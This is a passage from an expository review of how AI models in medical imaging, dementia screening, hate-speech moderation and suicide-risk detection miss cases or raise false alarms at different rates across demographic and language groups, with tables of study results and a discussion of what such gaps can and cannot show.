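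Gaps remained after resampling. The researchers measured performance with Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For Black patients, the detectors' J for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7% to 11.6% below their average across groups. For women, J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below average. Differences in age and disease rates therefore don't explain every gap, at least for this foundation model. An ordinary network trained directly on CheXpert had smaller disparities and better overall performance. J combines missed cases and false positives, so these figures are not gaps in miss rates. The resampling also could not correct wrong labels.

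### A comparison with radiologists

Some groups' illnesses may be harder to see on an X-ray. One way to check is to give the same images to doctors, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They mainly studied CheXzero, a research model that learned from X-rays and the accompanying reports without disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it compares an image with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one that the patient does not. The researchers set its thresholds to maximize Youden's J on separate images.

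One study compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that other experts had labelled by hand. On average the model did as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.917 for an enlarged central chest area, 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lungs. But its miss rates differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and between Black and white patients. The contrast was greatest between Black women and white men.

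If the radiologists found these cases about equally often in every group, the signs of disease must have been visible in the images, which makes it harder to attribute the model's gaps to the patients' anatomy. However, the correct answers used for scoring also came from experts reading the same kind of image, so an illness that every radiologist overlooks in some group would not count as a miss for either the model or the radiologists.

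The comparison also includes few people from some groups. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert's images, so a typical sample of 666 images would include about 36 from Black patients, and only some of those would show any given disease. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far smaller than such a sample can justify. It probably ran the test on repeated resamples of the same images and counted each as new evidence.

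Results were broadly similar in larger datasets. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero more often wrongly reported X-rays as clear for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. The rates of this error for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings in 39,053 Spanish X-rays that doctors had labelled by hand, each finding with more than 100 cases and an AUC of at least 0.7. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45.

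The largest gap was between age groups for breathing tubes in the neck. The model found all of them in one age group and none in the other, a gap of 100 points. Hospitals would rarely need AI to find these tubes because their own staff insert them. The largest gap between men and women was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules. This gap matters more, but it is based on only 102 cases.

CheXzero could estimate a patient's sex, age and race from an X-ray much better than chance, while the radiologists could barely guess race. This ability might help explain the gaps, but it doesn't prove that the model used this information when diagnosing. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for others.

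Training CheXzero without human labels didn't consistently make it fairer. On MIMIC-CXR, the dataset it was trained on, its gaps between groups were smaller than those of a conventional network with almost the same AUC. On data from other hospitals, the conventional network generally had smaller gaps.

### Changing only the thresholds

Some of these misses come from the choice of threshold rather than from the scores. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, isolated this effect for rare findings. They trained five versions of a research model on MIMIC-CXR, including some with methods meant to improve results for rare diseases or small groups. With the usual thresholds, chosen to maximize F1, every version missed between 85% and 89% of the rare findings.

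The researchers then changed one version's thresholds for 13 rare findings, leaving its scores unchanged. For each finding, they chose the threshold that gave the worst-served group the highest true-positive rate, as long as at least 5% of the flags were correct. They also tried a stricter minimum of 10%. The test covered 78,946 studies with 2,889 rare findings.

| Thresholds | Miss rate for rare findings | Flags per 100 studies |
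|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| At least 10% of flags correct | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| At least 5% of flags correct | 74.1% | 19.3 |

Compared with the usual thresholds, the 5% rule finds roughly 360 more of the 2,889 rare findings but adds about 10,200 flags, or 28 for each additional finding. The 10% rule finds about 160 more and adds some 550 flags, or between three and four for each. A hospital with few radiologists might accept the extra flags from the 10% rule but not those from the 5% rule. Because the 10% rule finds more cases than the usual thresholds and a larger share of its flags are correct, those thresholds were a poor choice even for a developer who didn't care about groups.

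Whether the new thresholds made the model fairer depends on the test of fairness. The table shows miss rates under the usual thresholds and under the 5% rule, and the gap between the worst-served group's miss rate and the overall rate.

| | Usual thresholds | 5% rule | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% | | |
| Worst-served sex | 91.2% | 79.5% | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |
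| Worst-served age group | 98.3% | 87.3% | 11.7 points | 13.2 points |
| Worst-served racial group | 94.5% | 88.0% | 7.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% | 3.6 points | 7.8 points |

The worst miss rate fell in every row, so the change is an improvement under the third view, which sets a minimum standard for every group. But the worst-served groups improved less than patients overall, and each ended up further from the overall rate. Someone who wants equal miss rates would still have reason to object, since the model misses 88% of rare findings in one racial group.

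All groups share the new thresholds, which avoids some practical problems that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise with separate thresholds for each group. The number of thresholds multiplies as developers combine race, sex, age and insurance, and many of the resulting groups are too small for developers to set a threshold reliably. People also describe their race differently at different times.

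Pham and colleagues saw a bigger improvement on a Vietnamese dataset, VinDr-CXR, where changing the thresholds alone cut the miss rate for rare findings from 47.1% to 26.9%. But flags rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. The test images contained only 56 rare findings, and about half the images had no usable record of the patient's sex. The researchers present their method as a way to measure the problem, not as a system ready for hospitals.

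### More false alarms for multilingual speakers

A model can also make the opposite error and flag too many healthy people in one group. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study of CognoMemory, an online tool for detecting early dementia from speech. A virtual agent asks 14 questions, such as what has been in the news recently, and a model classifies the speaker as healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. The study had 1,395 participants in the United Kingdom.

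The model wrongly classified 13.2% of healthy people who spoke only English (29 of 219) and 33.2% of healthy multilingual people (67 of 202) as impaired. The multilingual participants spoke Somali, Chinese or South Asian languages as well as English, and the error rate in each community was between 28% and 37%. The training data already included other healthy people from the same communities, so the model should have learned that such speech is normal.

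The difference in accuracy between the two groups seems to come more from the words people used than from their voices. Models that analysed only the sound of speech showed no significant difference, though they were less accurate overall (67%, against 73% for the best models using text). The speech-recognition software also made similar numbers of mistakes for both groups. When answering the memory questions, people with dementia tended to mention places, while healthy English speakers also named public figures such as prime ministers. Healthy South Asian participants often mentioned places such as Pakistan or Lahore, which the model may have treated as a sign of dementia.

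This study doesn't show whether the model misses dementia more often in multilingual people, because every multilingual participant was healthy. The researchers encountered multilingual people with cognitive impairment, but none knew enough English to complete the test. If the model tends to score multilingual speakers as impaired, its miss rate may even be lower among them than among other people. A check of miss rates alone could then fail to reveal this tendency, as with the searches of police photographs. People who could not take the test in English would not be counted in either the miss rate or the false alarm rate.

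### Smaller gaps, and none

Some studies find much smaller differences. *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness* (Colegate, Palipana and colleagues, 2024) tested a research model that predicts sudden declines in lung function, using records of 26,392 American patients. With one cutoff for everyone, the model caught 59.6% of declines in the next three months among Black patients and 62.7% among white patients. Among patients who had no decline, it correctly cleared 60.8% of Black patients and 64.1% of white patients.

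Both kinds of error were more common among Black patients, so a shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation here, though it might be for the chest X-rays. Giving each group its own best threshold made little difference. Better information might help more, since Black patients had fewer clinic visits per year and more often had genetic mutations that are uncommon among white patients. Colegate and colleagues found little or no difference in overall performance between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, even though only 7.7% of the patients were Hispanic, so a small group doesn't necessarily get a worse model.

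Eye screening provides examples of both a large difference between groups and no detectable difference. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* tested a glaucoma model, developed with photographs of Chinese patients, on people in the United Kingdom. Its sensitivity was 95.6% in the original population but 33.3% in the British one. Differences in eye anatomy may partly explain the drop, but the two populations were tested separately, so differences in the patients' other illnesses could also have contributed. The model's specificity rose from 92.0% to 97.4%, which suggests that a lower threshold for flagging glaucoma might have caught some of the missed cases.

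*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* evaluates a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The paper reports no significant differences in sensitivity or specificity by sex, race or ethnicity, or between combinations of these groups. The system detected the disease in 81.5% of all participants who had it, but the lower bound on that estimate was 76.9%. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise, so the study could have missed a gap of several points between groups.

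AI for diabetic eye screening has also moved beyond research. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes IDx-DR, which in April 2018 became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared to detect the disease autonomously. In its main trial of 900 participants, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. A system with those overall figures could still miss the disease much more often in one group than in another.

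The UC Davis Health model is also in use, and its miss rates differ between groups. Because it predicts hospital stays from health records, its results can't confirm what the studies of X-ray models found, but they show that a deployed model can have such a gap.

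## Evidence from content-safety classifiers

An auditor of a chest X-ray model can group the images by patient. Messages are harder to group because each has a writer, a language, and often a target. If a Black user writes a post in Spanish insulting immigrants, the post counts towards immigrants when the auditor groups by target, Black users when grouping by writer, and Spanish when grouping by language.

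A classifier's misses and false alarms can both harm the same community. Misses mainly hurt the people a message targets, and false alarms mainly hurt its writer, but people who share a language write most of the messages in it and are the targets of many of them.

### The same statement about seven groups

Comparing miss rates by target group is difficult with real posts. If a model misses more hate against women than against Muslims, the reason may be that the posts about women are more subtle. HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this problem by using templates, sentences with a gap for the name of a group. The suite has 3,728 short English statements, each with a human-checked label of hateful or not hateful. Its seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

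In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song used the 421 templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that exist in identical form for all seven groups. In September 2026 they gave the statements to four language models from Chinese developers and asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

A group's excess miss rate is the model's error on that group minus its average error on the other six, averaged over all hateful templates. For women, a template contributes 1 if the model misses the hateful statement about women but catches the other six, and 0 if it catches all seven.

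| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Excess miss rate for women | Hateful templates where changing the group changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 points | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 points | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 points | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 points | 0.9% |

A developer who chose a model by balanced accuracy would pick DeepSeek, which has the second-largest gap. MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy, but its gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

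Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.2%) and 15 of the 325 about immigrants (4.6%). The excess rates imply that it missed about three of the 1,625 statements about the other five groups. Its miss rate over all seven groups was therefore about 2.1%, less than a quarter of the rate for women.

Across the whole suite, Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, many of which were not subtle. Eight openly expressed dislike or disgust, four contained profanity, and nine used altered spellings. Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening," although it labelled the same sentence hateful when it was about every other group.

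Older classifiers had this problem too. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues found that classifiers built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

### Personal dislike or hate speech

The models' stated reasons suggest how the gap arises. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, and its stated reason was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful, describing it as an attack on a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women, in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and in 4 of 6 for GLM. When these models correctly labelled the same templates for other groups, at most 7% of their reasons treated the hostility as personal.

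A model's stated reason for a label may not reflect how it chose that label. But moderators may see these reasons beside flagged posts, so a pattern in them matters even if it doesn't explain the error.

Some of these distinctions may be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that Muslim" draws attention to religion. People probably also say "women like you" in private quarrels more often than "Muslims like you", and a model that had learned this would rate the first phrase as less likely to be hateful. Someone who wants equal treatment for equal risks might therefore accept a few of the misses.

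This defence doesn't work for a sentence about women in general. It also fits badly with how the models labelled other insults. All four mislabelled the same 26 statements. They labelled 24 of these hateful when HateCheck does not, because the statements abuse individuals or groups that it does not count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." So the models treated abuse of an individual as hate speech when it named no protected group, yet three of them often labelled abuse of women not hateful on the grounds that it was aimed at an individual.

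One possible remedy is to define hate speech in the prompt. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a reduction of about four points in either model, which would remove nearly all of DeepSeek's gap but less than half of Hy4's.

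Hy4's gap for women narrowed partly because the model did worse on immigrants. HateCheck's definition includes national origin but not immigration status. With this definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. It missed 27 statements about women instead of 30, which accounts for only about three-fifths of the fall in the gap. The extra misses on immigrants account for the rest, because they raised the average miss rate of the six comparison groups. This is a small case of levelling down, and an auditor who measured only the gap for women would have counted it as progress.

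Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not remove the gap either, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about one group as about another.

These figures don't estimate how much hate against women gets through on a real platform. The sentences are short and artificial, and Wang and Song tested no models from Western developers. But every group has the same number of hateful statements with the same wording, which rules out two common explanations for unequal miss rates: different base rates in the test and harder cases in one group.

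### False alarms, dialect and identity terms

Earlier research on moderation focused on false alarms. Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that a Google comment-scoring tool gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* explains that this happens because abusive training examples mention some groups unusually often, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

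In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with dialect. They trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by annotators. To group the tweets by the writer's dialect, they used a model that estimates from the words whether a tweet is in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in "white-aligned" English. One of the classifiers sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

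| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets labelled as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly labelled almost half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect as offensive. Accuracy hid these errors because few tweets in the collection were harmless, just as it can hide missed cases of a rare disease. Annotators had labelled 77% of all the tweets offensive, and the share was higher for tweets in African American English.

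An auditor who compared only miss rates would also have overlooked the problem. The last row of the table shows the miss rate for offensive and hateful tweets, which is lower for African American English. When tweets are grouped by writer, a low miss rate doesn't benefit the group, because it means the classifier catches nearly all of the group's offensive tweets. Sap and colleagues described the gap in false positives as a violation of equality of opportunity. This fits Hardt and colleagues' definition if a harmless tweet is the positive case and staying online is the benefit, a reversal like the one for "no finding" on an X-ray.

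The same pattern appeared in tweets from people who had reported their own race, where the classifiers labelled tweets by African American users offensive about 1.5 times as often as others. Some of this gap came from the annotators, who called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect. The classifiers were small and trained on Twitter data from 2017 and 2018, so the figures don't indicate how a current language model treats the dialect.

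Newer evidence on identity terms is more encouraging. On the full HateCheck suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only the 96 harmless templates that exist for every group, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from differences in which statements the suite includes for each group. By contrast, the gap in missed cases for women remained when the wording was identical.

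Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. HateCheck includes such statements for only some groups, so the controlled comparison excludes them. These false alarms still matter to a Black user whose friendly message is removed. Because the controlled comparison tests only whether a group's name changes the label, it can't measure how a model treats language that only some groups use.

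Content-safety classifiers have wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs for years. The four detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2021 flagged about 60% to 82% of statements that used them this way. In the 2026 tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a small guard model still flagged 52% of such statements.

When people speak to a model, researchers can also compare speakers. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 researchers to record harmful requests and stereotypes in five European languages. The resulting benchmark, RedVox, tests how a speech model answers rather than whether a classifier flags the request, so its results are only roughly comparable to miss rates.

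Savoldi and colleagues found no systematic difference between men and women across eight models. Two models showed small but statistically significant differences, with GPT-realtime-2 giving worse answers to men and Phi-4-Multimodal giving worse answers to women. The test could easily have missed modest differences because there were few speakers and they were unevenly spread, with nine men and one woman recording in German.

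Language made a clearer difference. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of the others.

### Hate in eleven languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten more languages, with 27 types of test in most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so it can't measure whether classifiers wrongly flag them outside English. Its Hindi statements are written in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is.

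Sabadin and colleagues used both suites to test five openly available systems: a list of offensive words, a classifier trained to detect toxic text, and three guard models. The guard models were PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The test for misses used about 140 examples of implicit hate per language, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The test for false alarms used harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows six of the eleven languages.

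| | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Romanised Hindi | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

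Qwen3Guard 8B misses implicit hate nine times as often in romanised Hindi as in English. It also flags a smaller share of harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in any other language tested, so a report that gave only false positives would make romanised Hindi look like the best-treated language. PolyGuard shows the same pattern.

The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for the language, so they match nothing in Latin letters. The list therefore flags no harmless statements in romanised Hindi, the best result of any language on that measure, but it also misses all of the implicit hate. A system may flag few harmless posts in a language because it can't process the language and so flags few posts of any kind.

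Lowering the threshold for romanised Hindi would not help much, because Qwen3Guard 8B's AUC in that language is 0.54, barely better than chance. Its AUC for Arabic is 0.59. Native speakers who labelled the same statements reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 in romanised Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic. The problem is in the model's scores, and fixing it would require better data or a better model.

A better model on average may not be better for these languages. The smaller Qwen3Guard missed 49.7% of implicit hate in Arabic and 72.1% in romanised Hindi, so the larger version missed more in both. It missed less in each of the other nine languages, and the simple average over all eleven fell from 33% to 24%. A buyer who saw only the averages would choose the larger model and would have no sign that it catches less hate in Arabic. (It also raises fewer false alarms in Arabic, 28.7% against 43.4%, so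 much of the change there comes from flagging less.)

PolyGuard flags a larger share of harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate in only one other language, romanised Hindi. An auditor who set a maximum miss rate for every language would still prefer PolyGuard to Qwen3Guard, because its highest miss rate is 40%, compared with 77% for Qwen3Guard. That choice would burden writers, because PolyGuard flags more than half of the harmless statements in every language.

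These tests used the guard models outside their intended task, since a hateful remark is not a request to a chatbot. This mismatch could distort the overall rates of both errors, but it is less likely to explain the differences between languages, because it was the same in all of them.

A more serious concern is that the statements in different languages are not translations of each other, so some of the differences may come from the wording. Each language also has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the order of the languages in the middle of the table means little, although the gap between English and romanised Hindi is far larger than chance would produce.

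All three researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser. The researchers argue that detectors should judge a message by what it does rather than which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq takes in some of its own work. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the models' outputs so others can check the results.

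*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) found another large gap between languages. The researchers wrote requests for articles presenting false claims as true and translated them into eight languages. They then gave 83,660 prompts in each language to three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model.

| | Llama Guard 1 flagged | Llama Guard 3 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 50.3% |
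| Arabic | 5.5% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 42.6% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 9.1% |

Llama Guard 3, from 2024, flagged English prompts almost five times as often as prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Khan and colleagues attribute such gaps to limited training data in some languages. That is plausible for Igbo, but the model flagged more prompts in Urdu than in English, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

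Many of the prompts, such as a false claim about employment figures, fall outside the harms that Meta designed Llama Guard to detect. Leaving these unflagged may reflect Meta's policy rather than a failure to understand the text. But the prompts were the same in every language, so the policy doesn't explain the result in Igbo.

The first Llama Guard missed more than 94% of the prompts in every language, so the gap between languages was only about 5 points. The third version flagged more prompts in all eight languages, including Igbo, but the gap grew to about 41 points. Judged by the gap alone, the first version looks fairer, even though this upgrade, unlike the move to the larger Qwen3Guard, made no language worse off.

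### Suicide risk

When a model misses a message from someone who is suicidal, the error harms the writer, so an auditor should compare the model's miss rates between groups of writers.

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested whether six language models recognized the risk of suicide or self-harm equally well for people with different identities. They used 1,154 social media posts whose authors had expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. They added one sentence to each post, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight". These sentences covered nine marginalized identities, including gay, trans, Muslim, disabled and immigrant, and four majority identities. A separate model then judged whether each reply explicitly recognized the risk.

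Each model recognized the risk at rates that differed by less than 2% between marginalized and majority identities. Each also offered a crisis line or similar help at nearly identical rates for both groups. Differences between models were far larger. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about 50% of cases and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 96% to 98%.

In this comparison, Phi-4-mini nearly satisfies equal opportunity but misses about half of the people at risk in both sets of identities. Switching to Gemini would help people with marginalized identities much more than closing the last two points of any gap between the groups would.

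Keeping the post the same isolates the effect of the stated identity but leaves out one likely source of unequal misses. People from different backgrounds may describe suicidal feelings differently, and a model may recognize some descriptions better than others. Adding "I'm Black" to another person's post doesn't test that. Goel and colleagues also excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status. Their result is good evidence that naming an identity doesn't make these models miss the risk, but weaker evidence that the models would work equally well for every group in practice.

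The replies did differ in how often models attributed a writer's distress to their identity when nothing in the post suggested a connection. In the Reddit posts, Gemini did this in 4.6% of replies to writers with marginalized identities and 0.5% of replies to writers with majority ones. The rate for immigrants was 14%, and it reached 34% in the second set of posts. One reply replaced a writer's money worries with worries about immigration status. An audit of miss rates would not detect this, because the model had recognized the risk and offered help.

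Goel and colleagues varied one identity at a time. *HALF* (2025) describes a test for combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. The test removes demographic clues from a post and then creates 18 versions of it, so an auditor could check whether a model handles, say, older women from one ethnic group differently.

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify high-risk calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, using either Arabic transcripts or English translations of the same calls. The best Arabic model found 66.7% of the high-risk calls in the test, and the best English model found 88.9%.

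The large apparent disadvantage for Arabic comes from a difference of only four calls, as the models found 12 and 16 of the test's 18 high-risk calls. That is too few to establish a difference. The results also came from different models, one built mainly for Arabic and the other for general use. Because the callers were the same people in both versions, the comparison bears on whether a helpline should translate its transcripts first, not on whether a model serves one group of callers better than another.

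Two other studies identify serious risks of missed cases but do not compare groups. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents and found that they failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, even with a prompt written for teenage users. The study leaves tests for young people with marginalized identities to future work. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) presents a research model that detects suicide risk in Reddit posts. Its data do not record the writers' race, sex or other protected characteristics, so nobody can calculate the model's miss rate for these groups.

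## What a gap in miss rates can and cannot show

Suppose an auditor finds that a model misses 10% of the positive cases in one group and 40% in another. The auditor can't tell from these percentages why the rates differ. The model may handle the second group badly, that group's cases may be harder for any model to detect, or the records may be wrong about who has the condition. Supporters of equal miss rates tend to suspect the model, while people who want equal treatment for equal risks tend to suspect a difference between the groups' cases.

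### Two lenders with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own criterion using two situations, which are easiest to picture as two lenders. In this example, a positive case is someone who would repay a loan.

One lender scores applicants on their past financial activity and the language they speak at home. Within each group, language does not predict repayment. But language reveals which group a person belongs to, and one group repays more often, so including it makes the score more accurate. Two applicants with the same financial record then get different scores because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to profiling.

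The other lender scores applicants on wealth alone. Its applicants' chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and one group repays more often only because it is richer. Using wealth doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make every combination of group, score and outcome equally common at the two lenders. If each lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, both get the same results.

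| | Group that repays more | Group that repays less |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 88% | 12% |
| Miss rate (reliable borrowers turned away) | 2% | 50% |
| False-positive rate (defaulters approved) | 50% | 2% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The scores are also calibrated within each group at both lenders. An audit of calibration, AUC and both error rates would therefore give the same result for the lender that profiles people by language and the lender that considers only their wealth.

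The remedy also has the same effect on both lenders' statistics. Either lender can bring both error rates to 16% in both groups, although its share of wrong decisions then doubles from 8% to 16%. The lender that uses language does this by dropping the language question, so it stops treating applicants differently because of their group. The lender that uses wealth has to start treating them differently, by demanding more wealth from applicants in the richer group than from those in the poorer one.

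Seeing the applicants' data would not help an auditor who didn't know what the columns meant. In the constructed example, the number for wealth equals the sum of the numbers for language and financial activity, so the same data fit both stories. Kusner and Loftus (*The long road to fairer algorithms*, 2020) note that many different causal explanations can produce the same data, and they recommend using experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. For example, a researcher could show health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent. The tests that swap group names in otherwise identical hateful sentences work the same way. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

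A developer usually knows what the features mean and can run experiments on the model, while an outside auditor often lacks that knowledge and access. That is a good reason to require the developer to explain a gap in miss rates, even though the gap proves nothing by itself.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

A good explanation of a gap in miss rates includes whether any model could have avoided it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl and colleagues at Google and several universities, examines models that are already as good as possible. These models give each person exactly the right probability for their features, so more data of the same kind would not improve them.

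Whether a model's miss rates are equal across groups depends on how the groups differ. In some tasks the features help cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to lung disease. In others the outcome causes the features, as when pneumonia leaves a shadow on an X-ray. In each kind of task, the groups can differ in two simple ways.

| | What is the same in both groups | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
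| Covariate shift | The risk that goes with given features | How common the features are | Smoking is equally dangerous in both groups, but one group smokes more |
| Outcome shift | How common the features are | The risk that goes with them | Both groups smoke equally, but one also breathes polluted air that nobody recorded |
| Label shift | How the condition looks | How common the condition is | Pneumonia looks the same on everyone's X-ray, but more people in one group have it |
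| Presentation shift | How common the condition is | How it looks | Heart attacks are equally common, but cause chest pain less often in one group |

Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. Of the four simple types, only label shift guarantees equal miss rates, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. Under label shift, ill people have the same distribution of features in both groups, so a model that uses only those features gives them the same distribution of scores. A single threshold then misses the same share of ill people in each group.

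That guarantee no longer holds once the model is given each person's group. In one of the simulations that Pfohl and colleagues ran, half of one group has the condition and a tenth of the other. The model uses a single measurement, which is higher on average in ill people and follows the same pattern in both groups. With these settings, the best model that uses only the measurement misses 28% of cases in each group if it flags everyone at 50% risk. The best model that also uses group membership flags people in the group where the condition is rare only at a higher measurement. It misses 54% of cases in that group and 16% in the other. Using group membership therefore lowers the share of wrong decisions from 13.9% to 11.4% but creates a 38-point gap in miss rates.

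Pfohl and colleagues found that information about the group generally improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift, where the other features already contain everything relevant. When it was added, sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, but net benefit improved. An auditor who looked only at miss rates could mistake such an improvement for harm to one group.

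A developer can cause this effect without entering anyone's group into the model, because features such as a chest X-ray can reveal it.

Presentation shift can produce a gap even when base rates are equal and the model uses the best possible rule for each group. In another simulation, half of each group is ill, but the measurements for ill and healthy people are only half as far apart in one group as in the other. The best possible model then misses 31% of cases in that group and 16% in the other. Patients in the group with more missed cases are at a real disadvantage. Retraining the model on the same measurement would not remove that disadvantage, though a better test might.

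Under covariate shift, the gap comes from how risk is spread within each group, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal base rates and one threshold. Supporters of equal treatment for equal risks are therefore right that a gap can appear without any fault in the model. But the theory assumes that the model is the best possible, which an auditor can't take for granted.

### Comparing like with like

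An auditor can check whether a known difference between the groups accounts for the gap. Suppose that in both groups a model misses 40% of cases among younger patients and 10% among older ones, and that the disease is equally common in the two groups at each age.

| | Cases in A | Missed in A | Cases in B | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| Older patients | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
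| All | 100 | 16 | 100 | 34 |

The miss rate is 16% in A and 34% in B. Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population so that its mix of patients matches B's. Each patient gets a weight equal to the share of people of that age who belong to B, which is 0.8 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones. The 100 younger cases in the two groups then count as 80, and the 100 older cases count as 20. The weighted misses are 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2, or 34 out of 100. This equals B's actual miss rate, so the model does no worse on B than on other patients of the same age. If the two rates had differed, something other than the age mix would have to explain the difference.

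The auditor's choice of what to match on should depend on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, matching people on their features accounts for the gap. Under outcome shift or presentation shift, it generally doesn't, because people with the same features have different risks in the two groups. Matching on the risk score accounts for the gap in these settings if the score is the best possible one for each group.

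Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass such a comparison. A model that uses only people's features must give the same prediction for any two people whose features are identical. If those features also determine the risk, matching on them removes any gap between the groups, whether the model is useless or the best possible.

In the example, younger patients may be hard for any model to diagnose, or the developer may have trained the model mostly on older patients. If more data on younger patients reduced their miss rate to 10%, the rate in both groups would fall to 10% and the gap would disappear. The reweighted comparison gives the same reassuring result in either case, because it checks only whether the model performs as well on B as on similar people in A, not whether it performs well on those people.

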